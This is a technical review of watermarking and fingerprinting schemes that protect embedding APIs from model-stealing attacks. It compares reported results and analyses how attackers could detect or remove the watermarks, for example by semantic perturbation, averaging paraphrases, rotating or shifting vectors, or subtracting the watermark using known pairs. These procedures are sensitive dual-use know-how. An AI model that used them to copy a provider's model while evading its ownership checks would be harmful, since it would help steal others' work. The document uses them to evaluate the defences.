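The results disagree most on ESpeW. Wang and colleagues reported p-values of around 10⁻¹⁰ or lower on all four datasets, and ESpeW still passed verification after they removed 1,000 components, by which point accuracy on SST2 had fallen to 73.57%. Li and colleagues found p-values above 0.34 on SST2 and AG News and above 0.03 on MIND, and verified the watermark only on Enron. Chen and colleagues then found p-values below 10⁻⁸ on every dataset.

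The share of overwritten positions probably explains much of the difference between the two later studies. Li and colleagues used 50%, two and a half times the designers' default, which makes the common direction much stronger. The designers had warned that large shares fail. The number of clusters and components can't explain the difference, since both studies used 20 clusters and removed 50 components.

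The effect of the share also depends on the embedding model. Wang and colleagues tested two newer models on Enron with 50 components removed. With Stella, Δcos was 62% at a 30% share but 10% at a 60% share. With NV-Embed, it fell less, from 72% to 53%. The result from Li and colleagues is therefore evidence that ESpeW can fail at a 50% share on ada-002, but it doesn't show that ESpeW fails at its default setting. Chen and colleagues say they used default settings, but their embeddings were further from the originals than the designers reported, so they may have used a different target or a larger share.

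The result may also depend on how the provider runs the test. Wang and colleagues send the target's text to the suspect model and use the embedding it returns instead of the provider's stored target. If the attacker has removed most of the target's direction, the stored target has little in common with anything the copy produces. The returned target has lost the same directions, but rescaling enlarges what is left, which can still link it to the marked texts even if little remains.

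This could help explain why CSE sometimes makes a watermark easier to detect. When Wang and colleagues removed just one component on SST2, EmbMarker's Δcos rose from 9.71% to 85.20%. They attribute this to the largest component containing similarity that all texts share. In their measurements for ESpeW, removing that component reduced clean texts' similarity to the target from 0.83 to 0.06, but trigger texts' similarity only from 0.94 to 0.72. An attacker who removes too few components can therefore make the watermark easier to detect than it was before.

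WARDEN's results are harder to reconcile. It passed all four of Li and colleagues' tests, with p-values below 0.0001 on SST2 and MIND and below 0.01 on AG News and Enron. All four results would still pass if the provider divided the 0.05 threshold by the number of targets, which is four, but those on AG News and Enron might not meet Wang and colleagues' stricter standard. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, WARDEN failed on AG News even without an attack, so their version may have been weak to begin with. Chen and colleagues found that WARDEN failed only on MIND, where the p-value was just above their threshold.

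A watermark with a single target can sometimes survive too. Yang and colleagues tested a version of RegionMarker, which marks texts by the region their embeddings fall in, with the same watermark embedding for every region. CSE defeated it on SST2, which they attribute to the shared embedding. But Chen and colleagues' GeoMark also moves all marked texts towards one target, and it passed on all four datasets. They attribute this to choosing marked texts from several separate neighbourhoods, which makes the target harder to reconstruct. On Enron, marking more texts around each neighbourhood's centre reduced the reconstructed target's similarity to the real one from 0.979 to 0.958, and verification worked again. With that small drop, the part of the target left outside the removed space grows from about 20% to 29% of the target's length. GeoMark also uses the target embedding that the suspect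 returns, which may contribute to the result.

WET's watermark remained detectable in every CSE test in both later studies, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. WET marks every text, so selecting suspicious pairs doesn't help the attacker, and removing 50 of 1,536 directions leaves most of the transformed embedding intact.

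## Are watermarks that follow the meaning of the text harder to find?

A watermark that follows the meaning of the text should resist one attack that exposes trigger-word schemes, but it leaves other traces that researchers have hardly looked for. EmbMarker and WARDEN, which use trigger words, blend the same target into an embedding whatever the rest of the text means. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can find marked texts by changing their meaning and checking how far their embeddings move. The later designs SemMark, RegionMarker and GeoMark use a text's meaning to decide whether to watermark it, but none of their papers tests this attack.

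### The Semantic Perturbation Attack

Suppose "day" is a trigger word. An attacker who doesn't know this buys the embedding of "Happy day", then buys another for the same text with an unrelated sentence added. The original part of the embedding moves because the meaning has changed, but the target part stays because the trigger word is still there. A marked embedding therefore moves less than an unmarked one.

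For each text, the attacker:

1. uses Sentence-BERT to search a million passages from Wikipedia for the ten least similar to the text;
2. adds each passage to the end of the text and buys the ten new embeddings;
3. computes the principal components of the eleven embeddings and adds up the variance along the largest ones.

A low total means that the embedding hardly moved. Across all texts, the totals form a large hump and a smaller one at the low end. The attacker deletes every text whose total falls below the dip between them.

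The attacker adds words instead of replacing them because a replacement might remove the trigger. Using ten passages limits the damage if one contains a trigger word. Randomly chosen passages worked on only some datasets, so the attacker searches for dissimilar ones. The search takes about 0.15 seconds per text, and a pool of 1,000 passages worked about as well as a pool of a million.

How much less a marked embedding moves depends on the target. If the target has weight Q and a similarity of c to both the old and the new original embedding, blending it in multiplies the squared distance between them by

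(1 − Q)² / [(1 − Q)² + Q² + 2Q(1 − Q)c]

With one trigger word in EmbMarker, Q is 0.25. If the target were unrelated to the texts (c = 0), the squared distance would shrink by 10%. At c = 0.8, close to the 0.83 that Wang and colleagues measured for clean embeddings, it shrinks by 39%. This attack is therefore easier because embeddings generally resemble each other.

Fei and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 texts from each dataset:

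| Dataset | Scheme | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts deleted | Share of deleted texts that were marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | EmbMarker | 95.7% | 2.3% | 75.6% |
| SST2 | WARDEN | 95.7% | 2.3% | 76.0% |
| AG News | EmbMarker | 97.7% | 19.6% | 42.1% |
| AG News | WARDEN | 96.9% | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Enron | EmbMarker | 91.5% | 1.3% | 90.2% |
| Enron | WARDEN | 92.9% | 2.1% | 84.7% |
| MIND | EmbMarker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
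| MIND | WARDEN | 84.2% | 1.2% | 68.1% |

On AG News, the attacker had to throw away about 30% of the purchased embeddings. Even so, classification accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point in seven of the eight cases, and by 1.8 points for WARDEN on MIND.

The attack clearly defeated EmbMarker, whose p-values rose from 10⁻⁵ or lower to around 0.1. The result for WARDEN is less certain because its p-values rose to the order of 10⁻², which could be above or below the 0.05 threshold. An earlier attack, ESSA, which adds a single token and checks whether it acts as a trigger, had left WARDEN's p-values at 10⁻⁶ or lower.

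The attacker needs eleven requests per text instead of one, or about 740,000 for the SST2 training set, and most of the texts sent are longer than the originals. The samples also had a high share of watermarked texts, between 3% and 13% judging from the table, compared with the roughly 1% implied by Peng and colleagues' test. The attack was less accurate when fewer texts were watermarked, but at the lowest shares tested the copied models did not learn the watermark anyway.

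### A learned watermark that still left a trace

The first version of *Your Fixed Watermark is Fragile* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) also proposed a defence. A neural network, the encoder, alters each marked embedding in a way that depends on the embedding itself. A second network, the decoder, has random weights that never change. The encoder is trained to keep the alteration small while still letting the decoder recover a secret vector from the altered embedding.

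Against this watermark, the attack found only 14% of the marked texts on AG News, 16% on Enron, 21% on SST2 and 53% on MIND. But these figures depend on where the attacker puts the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the totals rank marked texts ahead of unmarked ones at every possible threshold, and a perfect ranking scores 1:

| Dataset | EmbMarker | Learned watermark | Guessing (calculated) |
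|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| AG News | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Enron | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| MIND | 1.00 | 0.9999 | 0.03 |

On MIND, the attack ranked marked texts above unmarked ones almost perfectly. It missed nearly half the marked texts only because its threshold was too strict, and a looser one would have caught nearly all of them. On the other datasets, the learned watermark was harder to find but still clearly detectable. Running the same test on unwatermarked embeddings would be a useful control, since texts with trigger words may move less than others even without a watermark.

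The 2025 version presents a learned watermark only as a possible direction. Fei and colleagues found that verification became much harder once a copy had learned such a watermark, and they found the same when they tried to reproduce GuardEmb and ESpeW.

### SemMark: a signal computed from each embedding

In SemMark, a scheme by Li and colleagues, the position of a text's embedding determines whether it is watermarked. The scheme uses principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to six numbers, then computes six weighted sums of those numbers, using random weights, and records whether each is positive. The six yes-or-no answers divide the space into 64 regions, and the provider secretly picks half of them to carry the watermark.

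A smaller example uses two numbers, x = 0.3 and y = −0.2, and asks whether each of two sums is positive. Here x + y = 0.1 and y − x = −0.5, so the answers are "yes" and "no", and the text belongs to the yes-no region. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so they usually get the same answers. This technique is called locality-sensitive hashing.

If a text falls in a marked region, a trained network computes a signal from its embedding. The training has two aims. Each signal should have a similarity of 0.5 to its own embedding, and the signals of two texts should be similar if the texts are. For two embeddings with similarity x, the desired similarity between their signals is

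φ(x) = x + 1.5(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average similarity between embeddings. If x̄ is 0.8, two texts with a similarity of 0.7 should get signals with a similarity of 0.55. At 0.88, the desired similarity reaches 1, so training pushes any two texts closer than that towards the same signal. SemMark's signals therefore vary across a region, but texts with nearly the same meaning should receive nearly the same one.

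The signal's weight in the blend ranges from 0.25 to 0.30, with higher weights for embeddings in sparse regions, judged by their 50 nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues argue that this hides the signal better, and report that it raises similarity to the originals by an average of 1.81% compared with a fixed weight. Much of the gain may come from using less watermark overall, since by the design's formula, lowering every weight from 0.30 to 0.25 would raise the similarity from about 0.956 to 0.971.

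The provider keeps the six directions, the weighted sums, the marked regions and the network secret. An attacker could estimate the six directions by running principal component analysis on the purchased embeddings, especially if the texts resemble those the provider used. The sums are random, so the attacker would have to infer them from where the embeddings seem to shift. Reconstructing the network would be harder, but an attacker who only wants to discard marked texts doesn't need it.

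### RegionMarker: one target for each region

RegionMarker, from Yang and colleagues, uses a similar division with fewer regions. It reduces each embedding to four numbers and divides the resulting space into 16 regions, of which about three carry a watermark. Each marked region has its own target, the embedding of a real text. RegionMarker mixes this target into every embedding in the region with a weight of 0.2.

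Embeddings are unevenly spread, so without the reduction to four numbers, the SST2 texts fell very unevenly across the 16 regions, and a region chosen at random might contain almost none of them.

Yang and colleagues rely on keeping the reduction matrix and the choice of regions secret. But if the provider uses principal component analysis, the matrix comes from the data, so an attacker with similar texts could approximate it and would then have only four dimensions to search. If the attacker also knew the 16 regions, there would be only 560 ways to choose three of them. The random boundaries between regions are therefore probably harder to discover than the matrix.

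The provider could make the matrix harder to guess by replacing it with an auto-encoder, a neural network trained to compress data. Yang and colleagues found that this worked about as well, with a Δcos of 11.28% on SST2, against 11.90% for principal component analysis. Another method, UMAP, was a poor choice on SST2 because it placed no texts in the marked regions.

### GeoMark: neighbourhoods far from the target

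GeoMark, by Chen and colleagues, returns to a single target but controls which texts receive it. The provider picks an ordinary embedding as the target and chooses five other embeddings, called anchors, by farthest point sampling. Each new anchor is the embedding farthest from its nearest neighbour among the points already chosen.

For example, if the target is at 0 on a line and the other embeddings are at 2, 5, 9 and 10, the first anchor is the embedding at 10, because it is farthest from the target. The second anchor is the embedding at 5, because it is 5 away from the nearest of the target and the first anchor, while the embeddings at 2 and 9 are only 2 and 1 away.

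The provider sets a radius around each anchor to include the closest 4% of a reference collection, so the five neighbourhoods together cover up to 20% of texts. If an embedding e_o falls inside any of them, the customer receives e_o + 0.4w rescaled to length 1, where w is the target. The provider adds the target only once, even if the embedding falls inside two neighbourhoods.

The target, the anchors and the radii are secret, but the rule for choosing anchors gives the attacker a clue. Farthest point sampling tends to select outliers, so an attacker who runs it on purchased embeddings may find some of the same extreme areas, even with a different starting point. The attacker could then check whether the texts in each area seem to have shifted towards a common point.

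### Why a natural-looking watermark is harder to prove

Even without a watermark, a region of related texts may be closer to a particular target than other texts are. This makes a watermark there somewhat harder to find, but it can also make a model that wasn't copied look like a copy.

When Li and colleagues replaced SemMark's network with one fixed signal, models trained on unwatermarked embeddings had p-values below 0.01 on all four datasets, which would wrongly suggest a watermark. With the network, whose signals keep a similar distance from every embedding, these p-values were above 0.17.

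Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their implementation of RegionMarker, which they wrote from the published description because no official code was available. It flagged unwatermarked models on Enron (p < 0.006) and on AG News and MIND (p < 10⁻¹⁰). This may be partly because RegionMarker, like WARDEN, keeps the strongest of several test results.

GeoMark deals with this by keeping its anchors far from the target, so the marked texts start out no closer to it than other texts. Its p-values for unwatermarked models were above 0.38 on all four datasets. With randomly placed anchors, the average p-values were also high, but those of individual runs on SST2 and AG News fell below 0.05.

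### Would smaller changes in meaning expose them?

Fei and colleagues describe an attack that adds a passage chosen to change the meaning as much as possible. In a region-based scheme, this would often move the text out of its marked region and switch the watermark off. The embedding would then lose its fixed part and might move further than an unmarked one, so the test would fail to detect the watermark.

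An attacker could instead make small changes, such as light rewording, that keep the text in the same region. The fixed part would then stay, as it does with a trigger word. The earlier formula, adapted to each scheme, gives the following reductions in squared distance:

| Scheme | Assumed similarity between text and watermark | Reduction in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker, one trigger word | 0.8 | 39% |
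| RegionMarker | 0.8 | 32% |
| GeoMark | 0.75 | 43% |
| SemMark, if nearby signals are identical | 0.5 | 34% |

By this estimate, following the meaning does not make the fixed part much weaker, but it removes the attacker's easiest comparison, between a marked text and similar unmarked ones. EmbMarker allows this comparison because two similar headlines can differ in whether they contain a trigger word. In a region-based scheme, texts similar to a marked one are usually marked too. The attacker would have to predict how far rewording a text should move its unmarked embedding, perhaps from how far the same rewording moves its Sentence-BERT embedding, and such predictions may be too rough.

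An attacker could also look for the boundaries between regions. At a typical weight of 0.275, SemMark moves an embedding by a distance of about 0.27. Adding a comma to a text would barely move its embedding in most cases, but if the comma carried the text across a boundary, the embedding would jump by roughly that distance. The attacker could map the boundary by repeating this with many texts. RegionMarker and GeoMark also switch their watermarks on and off abruptly. A provider could soften the jump by fading the watermark in near each boundary, but the embeddings there would then be weaker evidence.

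Finding the marked texts would also help the attacker less than it does with trigger words. Texts marked by trigger words are scattered across many subjects, so the attacker can delete them with little loss of accuracy. SemMark marks about half of all regions, and deleting a whole region would leave the copy with few or no examples of certain meanings.

### Detect-Sampling tests the queries

An attacker can also try to recognise the provider's verification queries. EmbMarker's queries are strings of trigger words, which look odd beside ordinary text. SemMark uses 1,000 ordinary texts instead, half from marked regions and half from unmarked ones.

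Li and colleagues tested this with an attack they call Detect-Sampling. They trained a BERT classifier to separate 10,000 normal sentences from 10,000 strings of random tokens. The attacker puts this classifier in front of the copied model and answers any suspicious query with a randomly sampled embedding. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall in the EmbMarker test:

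| Dataset | F1, EmbMarker | F1, WARDEN | F1, SemMark | Ordinary texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 2.2% | 27% |
| MIND | 93.3% | 94.1% | 19.6% | 12% |
| AG News | 98.5% | 98.8% | 3.8% | 1% |
| Enron | 73.7% | 75.4% | 55.5% | 68% |

The classifier caught 98% of EmbMarker's queries on every dataset, and verification failed for EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW. SemMark still passed verification on all four datasets. On Enron, the classifier flagged about 60% of both SemMark's queries and the ordinary texts, probably because short email subject lines resemble random words. Its F1 score there was 55.5%, but flagging everything would have scored 66.7%, since the test used equal numbers of each.

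The attack can also degrade the attacker's copied service. On Enron, it would have given about two thirds of ordinary texts a random embedding, making the service nearly useless for email.

SemMark's pass on Enron is also weaker than its p-value suggests. The attack cut Δcos from 5.95% to 0.13%, but the p-value stayed below 10⁻¹⁰. In a smaller test with a verification set of 200, the p-value was still below 0.001 even though Δcos was −1.63%. A copied watermark should produce a positive Δcos, so the difference that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected there doesn't point to copying.

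Detect-Sampling therefore measures the stealth of the queries but not of the dimensions, because its classifier uses texts, not embeddings. For example, Shetty's added dimensions need no trigger words, so a provider could verify them with ordinary texts and pass this test, even though correlation analysis exposes them.

### The tests that are missing

None of the three papers reports a correlation or importance test on individual dimensions, or an attack designed to target its own scheme. All three test CSE and changes to the dimensions. Chen and colleagues also test paraphrasing, and Yang and colleagues test both paraphrasing and further training of the copy. These experiments test whether attackers can remove the watermark, not whether they can find it.

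The direct evidence for stealth is mostly the similarity between watermarked and original embeddings. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite similarities above 0.95 to demonstrate stealth. But as with WET, this similarity is little evidence that the watermark is hidden from an attacker who has only the purchased embeddings, and small changes can be conspicuous if they follow a pattern.

A test of individual dimensions would probably find little. If two typical texts have a similarity of 0.8, GeoMark would add a correlation of only about 0.03 between two typical columns, and SemMark would add about 0.09 at most, even if all its signals pointed the same way. Both figures are far below Shetty's threshold of 0.4 and no larger than the correlations that Takeshita and colleagues found in ordinary embeddings. Importance weights would reveal no more, because these schemes spread the watermark over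 all the columns.

The lack of attacks on the schemes themselves matters more. GeoMark marks up to 20% of texts, so its shift could account for 2–3% of the variance in the whole table, enough to rank among the largest principal components of some models. An attacker might not recognise this component as a watermark, because it would look like a normal component that separates one group of subjects from the rest. But an attacker who knew GeoMark's published rule could look for a component along which the outlying areas had all moved in the same direction.

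A researcher could test this by giving an attacker the published algorithm and some purchased embeddings, but none of the secrets, then counting how many marked texts the attacker finds and how many unmarked ones they flag by mistake. Fei and colleagues reported both figures for EmbMarker and WARDEN. Without the same figures for SemMark, RegionMarker and GeoMark, the claim that attackers would struggle to find these watermarks is plausible but untested.

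## Can an attacker defeat a watermark without finding it?

An attacker can defeat a watermark without finding it if the attack suits the type of watermark. Rewording texts before buying their embeddings weakens watermarks that depend on trigger words, and rearranging the numbers in every vector defeats the published test for WET. Neither attack requires the attacker to know where the watermark is, or even whether there is one, so hiding it better does not protect against them.

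### Averaging several rewordings

Suppose "masterpiece" is a trigger word. An attacker who wants the embedding of the review "What a masterpiece!!!" can have a language model reword it several times, and some of the rewordings will leave out the word. The attacker buys an embedding for each rewording, averages the embeddings, and trains the copy to return that average for the original review.

Shetty and colleagues tested this attack in the WET paper using GPT-3.5, the paraphrasing model DIPPER, and the translation model NLLB, which translated each text into another language and back. They generated up to five rewordings per text and discarded those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. At the GPT-3.5 prices they give, rewording all four datasets five times would cost about $80, plus the cost of the extra embeddings.

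The result depends on the prompt given to the language model. Shetty first asked GPT-3.5 to include relevant background, and it expanded the one-word email subject "tenaska" into a paragraph about an energy company. Added text can bring in new trigger words, so Shetty switched to a plainer prompt, which returned "Tenaska".

A simplified calculation in the WET paper shows how averaging the embeddings of several rewordings dilutes the watermark. If each word has a 0.5% chance of being a trigger, a 50-word text has a 22% chance of containing at least one. If five rewordings contain triggers independently, the chance that three or more do is only 7.6%, so few averages are strongly watermarked.

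In this calculation, the attack breaks the link between trigger words and the target embedding but doesn't change the average amount of watermark across all texts. The copy's training data contains a little of the target for texts with and without triggers, while the provider's test measures the difference between the two. Real rewordings keep some trigger words, so they weaken the link without removing it.

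A control experiment supports this explanation. When Shetty and colleagues trained copies on the rewordings without averaging their embeddings, WARDEN's Δcos on SST2 rose from 2.6% to between 6.7% and 8.7%. With averaging, it fell to about 1%. The table shows WARDEN's AUC, with ranges covering the three tools:

| Dataset | WARDEN, no attack | WARDEN, after averaging | No watermark, after averaging |
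|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 97.4% | 67.5–72.0% | 42.3–58.0% |
| SST2 | 86.8% | 69.4–75.9% | 59.5–70.8% |
| MIND | 98.1% | 79.4–97.8% | 70.8–76.3% |
| AG News | 100% | 100% | 84.5–88.5% |

The last column matters because innocent models do not always score near 50%. On SST2, the attack left watermarked copies barely distinguishable from unwatermarked ones, but on MIND only GPT-3.5 came close to that. The attacker lost at most 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

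The attack failed on AG News, whose texts are about four to seven times as long as those in the other datasets. In the same calculation, a 250-word text has a 71% chance of containing a trigger, and there is an 86% chance that at least three of five rewordings contain one. At those rates, averaging makes strong watermarks more common. But Shetty and colleagues point out that attackers choose their own texts, so they can copy the service using short ones.

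Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with NLLB and the newer GPT-4o-mini. WARDEN and ESpeW both failed verification on SST2, with p-values above 0.25, and both passed on AG News. On Enron, ESpeW failed and WARDEN passed, though WARDEN's p-values, reported as below 0.01 and 0.02, might not meet Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005. RegionMarker passed on all four datasets, because a reworded text usually stays in the same region of meaning.

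### Why WET survives averaging

Averaging does not disturb WET's multiplication by the secret matrix T. Let x₁, …, x_P be the original embeddings of P rewordings. The customer receives αᵢTxᵢ for each one, where αᵢ = 1/‖Txᵢ‖ rescales the result to length 1. The average is

(1/P) Σ αᵢTxᵢ = T[(1/P) Σ αᵢxᵢ]

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of the original embeddings, so the attacker's average is still T times a vector, and reversing T recovers that vector. If the rewordings have nearly the same meaning, the recovered vector will be close to the original text's embedding.

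For example, suppose the two watermarked values are ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂ and ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂, where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the two dimensions of one embedding. If two rewordings have original embeddings [1, 0] and [0.6, 0.8], their watermarked embeddings are [0.89, 0.45] and [0.67, 0.74] after rescaling. The watermarked embeddings average to [0.78, 0.59], and reversing the transformation gives [0.97, 0.40], which points between the two originals.

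The experimental results are consistent with the proof. WET's AUC stayed at 100% for all three tools on all four datasets, and its Δcos fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

### Shifting, shortening and rotating the embeddings

An attacker can also change the vectors themselves. Yang and colleagues moved every value 100 places along, wrapping the last values round to the front. This hardly affected accuracy, but WET failed on all four datasets, with Δcos between −2.5% and −0.2%. WARDEN, ESpeW and RegionMarker passed every time. In another test, the researchers kept only the first 1,024 dimensions. They counted WET as failing without measuring anything, because its matrix no longer fitted the vectors.

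A provider could probably repair both failures. A shift is a circulant matrix, and multiplying circulant matrices in either order gives the same result. Reversing WET on a shifted embedding therefore gives the original embedding shifted by the same 100 places, and the provider can try all 1,536 possible shifts. For a shortened vector, the provider can drop the rows of T that produced the missing values. Shetty's test with 50 transformed dimensions kept an AUC of 100%, which suggests that the remaining 1,024 would be more than enough.

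Reducing the dimensions by principal component analysis is harder to undo, because each new dimension combines all the old ones. Li and colleagues reduced the purchased embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to 1,024 this way before training the copy. To test the copy, the provider fitted a matrix that mapped its output back to the 1,536 watermarked dimensions, using texts outside the verification set. WET still failed on three datasets:

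| Dataset | WET's p-value | WET's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | above 0.57 | 93.08% → 93.35% |
| MIND | below 0.02 | 76.89% → 75.94% |
| AG News | above 0.08 | 93.40% → 92.46% |
| Enron | above 0.98 | 94.20% → 92.47% |

EmbMarker, WARDEN, ESpeW and SemMark kept p-values below 10⁻⁹. WET's failure is surprising, since the fitted matrix should restore most of the watermarked embedding. One possible reason is that reversing T magnifies some directions up to about 150 times as much as others, and principal component analysis may discard some of the most magnified ones because it drops the directions with the least variation.

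Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, consider three other changes:

- Rotation turns all the embeddings together, which preserves their lengths, angles and distances.
- Scaling multiplies every embedding by the same number, which preserves angles and the ratios between distances.
- Translation adds the same vector to every embedding, which preserves distances but changes cosine similarities.

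After a random mixture of all three, classifiers trained on the altered embeddings lost between 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues use algebra to argue that these changes defeat EmbMarker, the learned watermark from Fei and colleagues, and WET. For example, a 180-degree rotation can reverse the sign of every number in an embedding, which turns an EmbMarker Δcos of 4% into −4%. But this assumes that the provider compares the suspect's embeddings with a stored target.

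To get round this, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2023 using the suspect's own embedding of the target text, as Wang and colleagues later did with ESpeW. If the attacker rotates every embedding, that embedding rotates too, so the similarities stay the same. Peng and colleagues proved this for any change that preserves similarities. Under a dimension shift, their modified test gave a Δcos of 2.5% to 8.6%, with p-values below 10⁻⁵ on all four datasets.

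Their proof does not cover translation, which changes cosine similarities. However, a provider could measure distances between the returned embeddings without rescaling them first, since translation leaves these distances unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' argument about scaling does not apply to WET's published test either, because they measure the distance between the recovered and original embeddings, whereas WET uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on their length.

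Yang and colleagues tested three more changes on RegionMarker, using only SST2: a random reordering of the dimensions, a nonlinear rescaling of the values, and a random projection. RegionMarker passed all three, but Δcos fell from 11.9% to between 3.2% and 3.8%. Reordering preserves every similarity, so, by Peng and colleagues' proof, it cannot weaken a test that uses the returned target. Δcos probably fell because the test relied on the copy's imperfect version of the target.

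### Why WET's strength and weakness have the same cause

In the attacker's table, each row is a text and each column is a dimension. Averaging rewordings combines rows, while rotating or reducing the embeddings combines columns. WET's watermark is a rule that connects the columns to the provider's original dimensions. The same rule holds in every row, so it survives averaging. Rotating or reducing the embeddings changes the rule, and T no longer reverses it.

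EmbMarker's watermark is a relationship between rows, in which texts with trigger words lie closer to the target text than other texts do. Rotating all the embeddings preserves this relationship, but averaging marked rows with unmarked ones weakens it.

An attacker who doesn't know which kind of watermark the provider uses could therefore both reword the texts and transform the vectors. Yang and colleagues tested these attacks separately, so RegionMarker's success against each one does not show that it would survive both together.

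### Estimating the attacker's transformation

An attacker could overwrite WET by multiplying the purchased embeddings by a secret matrix of their own, U. A copy trained on the results would return approximately UTx, so the provider would have to reverse U before reversing T could recover x.

The provider can estimate U because it can produce its own watermarked embedding of any text. It sends several thousand texts to the suspect service and finds the matrix that best maps the returned embeddings to its own watermarked embeddings of those texts. It then applies this matrix to the suspect's embeddings of a separate set of texts and runs WET's usual test on the results. In Li and colleagues' work, the provider used this kind of fit after the dimension reduction.

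This repair could lead to false accusations. Two independently trained embedding models may contain much of the same information, so a flexible matrix could also turn an innocent model's embeddings into good approximations of the provider's. Reversing T would then recover the originals even though the innocent model never learned the watermark, because the fitted matrix would include T. To guard against this, the provider could restrict the matrix to simple changes, such as rotations, or run the same fit on models it knows are innocent.

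### Adding noise or training further

Adding random noise is a poor attack on WET because it ruins the embeddings before it hides the watermark. These are Shetty and colleagues' figures for SST2 at five noise levels, with the expected similarity to the noise-free embedding calculated from the amount of noise:

| Noise per dimension | Similarity to the noise-free embedding | Accuracy | Δcos | AUC |
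|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 91.40% | 64.78% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 84.29% | 18.09% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 73.74% | 9.17% | 99.55% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 53.67% | 1.79% | 69.03% |
| 1.00 | 0.03 | 51.72% | 0.86% | 59.32% |

Even the lowest noise level would fall short of Sharma's similarity limit of 0.95. At a noise level of 0.10, the classifier lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, but the provider could still identify almost every watermarked embedding. The loss was larger on MIND, where accuracy fell to 70.37% at the lowest noise level and 49.83% at 0.10.

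Verification keeps working under so much noise because the embeddings have many dimensions. The cosine similarity between unrelated vectors with 1,536 dimensions typically varies by only about 0.026 around zero. A Δcos of 9%, or 0.09, is still more than three times that variation. At a noise level of 0.50, Δcos is smaller than the variation, and the AUC drops sharply.

An attacker could instead try to overwrite what the copy has learned. Yang and colleagues took copies trained on SST2 with RegionMarker and trained them further on clean data from each of the other three datasets. The watermark remained detectable, with Δcos between 3.8% and 8.9% and p-values below 10⁻⁴.

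### Fingerprinting without changing the embeddings

Zhang and colleagues also propose POSTER, a test that needs no watermark. It leaves the provider's model and embeddings unaltered, so an attacker has nothing hidden to find. It relies on the fact that a model trained to copy another arranges texts in nearly the same pattern. This kind of test is called fingerprinting because it uses a property the model already has.

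The provider sends the same 5,000 texts to its own model and to the suspect service, then:

1. fits a sphere to the suspect's embeddings and uses its radius to undo any scaling;
2. subtracts the average from each set of embeddings and finds the rotation that best matches the two sets;
3. uses the averages to estimate and undo any translation;
4. measures the average squared distance between the aligned embeddings and its own;
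5. compares this distance with the distances to three other models, using a t-test.

On the four text datasets, the p-values were about 0.001 or lower, both without an attack and after a mixture of rotation, scaling and translation. Alignment reduced the average squared distance to 0.02–0.03, about the same as for untransformed copies.

With 1,000 texts or fewer, however, POSTER did not reach its threshold on any text dataset. A possible reason is that the sphere's centre and radius in 1,536 dimensions involve 1,537 unknown numbers, which fewer texts cannot determine. The image models in the same study had 128 dimensions, and their results improved sharply between 100 and 200 images, consistent with this explanation.

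A more serious gap is that every suspect in the published tests was a copy, so the results do not show how often POSTER would wrongly flag a model that was not copied. The published formula may also be biased towards flagging suspects. It aligns the suspect with the provider's model, then uses that same alignment to measure the suspect's distance to the three comparison models. Even a suspect that was not copied could therefore end up closer to the provider's model.

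An attacker who knows about POSTER could also use a transformation that POSTER is not designed to undo. A matrix like WET's stretches some directions more than others, which no rotation can fully reverse. WET's matrix lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues did not test POSTER against such a matrix.

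## What can an attacker learn from pairs of clean and watermarked embeddings?

An attacker can completely undo some watermarks with a handful of known pairs. The attacker needs fewer pairs when the provider's alterations have more in common. If the provider adds the same shift to every embedding, one pair is enough to find it, while recovering a general secret matrix takes about as many pairs as the embedding has dimensions. HaloMark, which draws a new alteration for every embedding, withstood 100,000 pairs on some embedding models but failed after ten on others.

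### Who could have such pairs?

Pairs are easiest to get when the model behind the service is public, because anyone can run it to compute the clean embeddings. But someone who can run the model has little reason to copy it. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) studied secret transformations of stored embeddings where the model is public.

For imitation attacks, therefore, only closed models matter, and their pairs come from the leaks and saved vectors described earlier. These sources are limited, but a few pairs could let the attacker remove the watermark from a much larger set of purchased embeddings.

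Many imitation attackers have no pairs, as Shetty and colleagues assume for WET. If the provider has watermarked every embedding from the first day and nothing leaks, no customer sees a clean embedding.

### Subtracting the watermark

Suppose the provider adds the same vector to every embedding. The attacker knows that one text's original embedding is [0.30, −0.20, 0.60] and its watermarked embedding is [0.35, −0.20, 0.50]. Subtracting the original from the watermarked embedding gives the added vector, [0.05, 0, −0.10], which the attacker can then subtract from every other embedding. Sharma tested the attack on a simplified version of HaloMark that alters every embedding in the same way. The AUC fell from 100% to 50%, and one pair worked as well as 100,000.

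Blending and rescaling make the sum slightly harder. In EmbMarker, which mixes a secret target into texts with trigger words, the difference between the two embeddings varies from text to text. But the target always lies in the plane that contains the original and the marked embedding. Two marked texts give two planes, and in 1,536 dimensions these normally meet only along the target's direction. For example, take two texts that EmbMarker has blended half and half with the target:

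| Original | Marked | 1.41 × marked − original |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5] | [0.71, 0.71, 0, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] |
| [0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5] | [0.71, 0, 0.71, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] |

Both texts lead to the same target. Two pairs are enough by this calculation, provided both texts contain trigger words.

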